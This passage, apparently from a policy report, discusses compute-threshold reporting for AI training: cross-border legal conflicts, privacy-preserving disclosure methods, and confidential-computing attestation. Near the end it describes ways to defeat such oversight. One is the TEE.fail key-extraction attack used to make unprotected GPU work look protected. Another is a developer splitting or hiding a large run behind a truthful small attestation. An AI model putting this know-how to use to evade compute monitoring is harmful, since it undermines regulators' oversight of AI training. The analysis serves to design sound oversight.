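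A 2016 EU directive on trade secrets lets a company take legal action against anyone who unlawfully obtains or reveals information that is valuable because it is secret. Daily chip counts could well qualify. However, the directive does not stop authorities from collecting information that the law entitles them to, so a developer can't refuse a valid request by calling its usage records secret. It can insist that officials protect those records, because the AI Act requires the Commission to keep the trade secrets it receives confidential.

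### Records held in another country

Suppose American investigators want the usage records of a French developer that rents chips from an American provider in Paris. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid subpoena, court order or warrant must hand over the customer records it controls, wherever it stores them. But under the GDPR, a foreign order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would break EU or national law. The provider could therefore face penalties in the US for withholding the records and in the EU for handing them over.

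Foreign authorities may find it easier to get records from American providers. The Stored Communications Act bans providers from volunteering customer records to American authorities but not to foreign ones, so it would not prevent an American provider from sending usage totals to the European Commission, though the customer's contract might. China's stricter Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

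Governments can solve part of this problem by agreement. The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia that let investigators request data directly from each other's providers, but these cover serious crime, not routine reports on AI training. Bernabei and colleagues expect disputes even among allies, and cite a French government commission which complained that Biden's executive order on AI would strengthen American dominance. More modestly, each government could collect records from data centres on its own territory and share only the totals for customers near a threshold.

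### Ways to disclose less

A regulator that wants to check a compute threshold doesn't need to know everything a provider knows.

| Method | What the regulator receives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only above a threshold | Figures for the largest customers | Developers do this in the EU; cloud providers have no such duty |
| Coarse totals | Rounded, regional or half-yearly figures | Proposed |
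| Pseudonymous customer numbers | Usage under a code instead of a name | Proposed for combining providers' records |
| Records kept until requested | Nothing until it makes a legal demand | Providers already keep bills and answer such demands |
| Confidential computing | A signed answer to a specific question | On sale for protecting data; still research for checking training |

Reporting only above a threshold leaves out most customers, but the timing of a report can still reveal what a customer is doing. If a provider must send an alert as soon as a customer reaches 80% of the threshold, anyone who sees the alert knows that a large run may be under way. Sending all reports on the same date each year would hide this, but the reports would arrive too late for a regulator to stop a run.

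Rounding also makes totals less accurate. If five providers each round a customer's usage to the nearest million GPU-hours, the total could be wrong by up to 2.5 million, more than a third of the 7 million H100-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Providers could round more finely for customers near the threshold, or give exact figures to one trusted body that publishes only rounded ones.

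Pseudonyms work best for medium-sized customers. Only a handful of companies use more than a million H100-equivalents, so an official could probably recognise OpenAI from its total alone. If providers created pseudonyms by applying a public formula to company registration numbers, an official could apply the same formula to every known AI company's number and look for matches. A secret key prevents this, but every provider has to use the same key for a customer's pseudonyms to match across providers, and somebody has to be trusted with it. In Europe, a 2025 Court of Justice ruling means that pseudonymised data about people may fall outside the GDPR for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify them.

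Leaving the records with providers reveals the least about customers in normal times, and a court can review a demand for one customer's records more easily than a constant flow of reports. But the regulator has to know which customers to ask about, so it would probably miss a developer that had split its training among several providers, unless somebody tipped it off.

### Proving a fact without showing the code

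Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or on the network, but a chip normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing protects the data during the work as well, by running the program in a part of the hardware that the cloud provider can't read. Lu notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell versions of this, and that Google specifically advertises it for AI. Customers use it to keep their data from the provider and other outsiders. The same hardware could also help a developer prove something to a regulator:

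1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When a program starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, which changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key. The regulator checks the signature and knows which program is running. This is called attestation.
4. The program counts the operations used in training and issues a signed statement, for example that the run used less than 10^25 FLOP.

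The regulator would have to inspect the counting program beforehand, but would not need to see the model or its training data. In principle, the statement could also cover facts missing from a bill, such as whether generated text went to users or into a training set.

This last use is still being researched, and Heim and colleagues expected in 2024 that it would need more development. An attested statement also covers only the program that made it. A developer could truthfully report a small run on one group of chips while doing a large one elsewhere, so the regulator would still need the provider's list of which chips each customer had.

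The hardware must also withstand tampering. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. They used stolen keys to make unprotected work on an NVIDIA GPU look protected. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has but a cloud customer doesn't.

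Bernabei and colleagues suggest that software on the chips should collect only limited information, such as snapshots of a model's parameters or whether its training passed a threshold. A full snapshot would give a thief a copy of the model, whereas a thief would learn almost nothing from a yes-or-no answer about the threshold. The fingerprints in Shavit's scheme avoid exposing the model this way, but inspectors would still need the training records to check them. Lu accepts that the figures that raise the fewest privacy concerns are often the least informative about risk.
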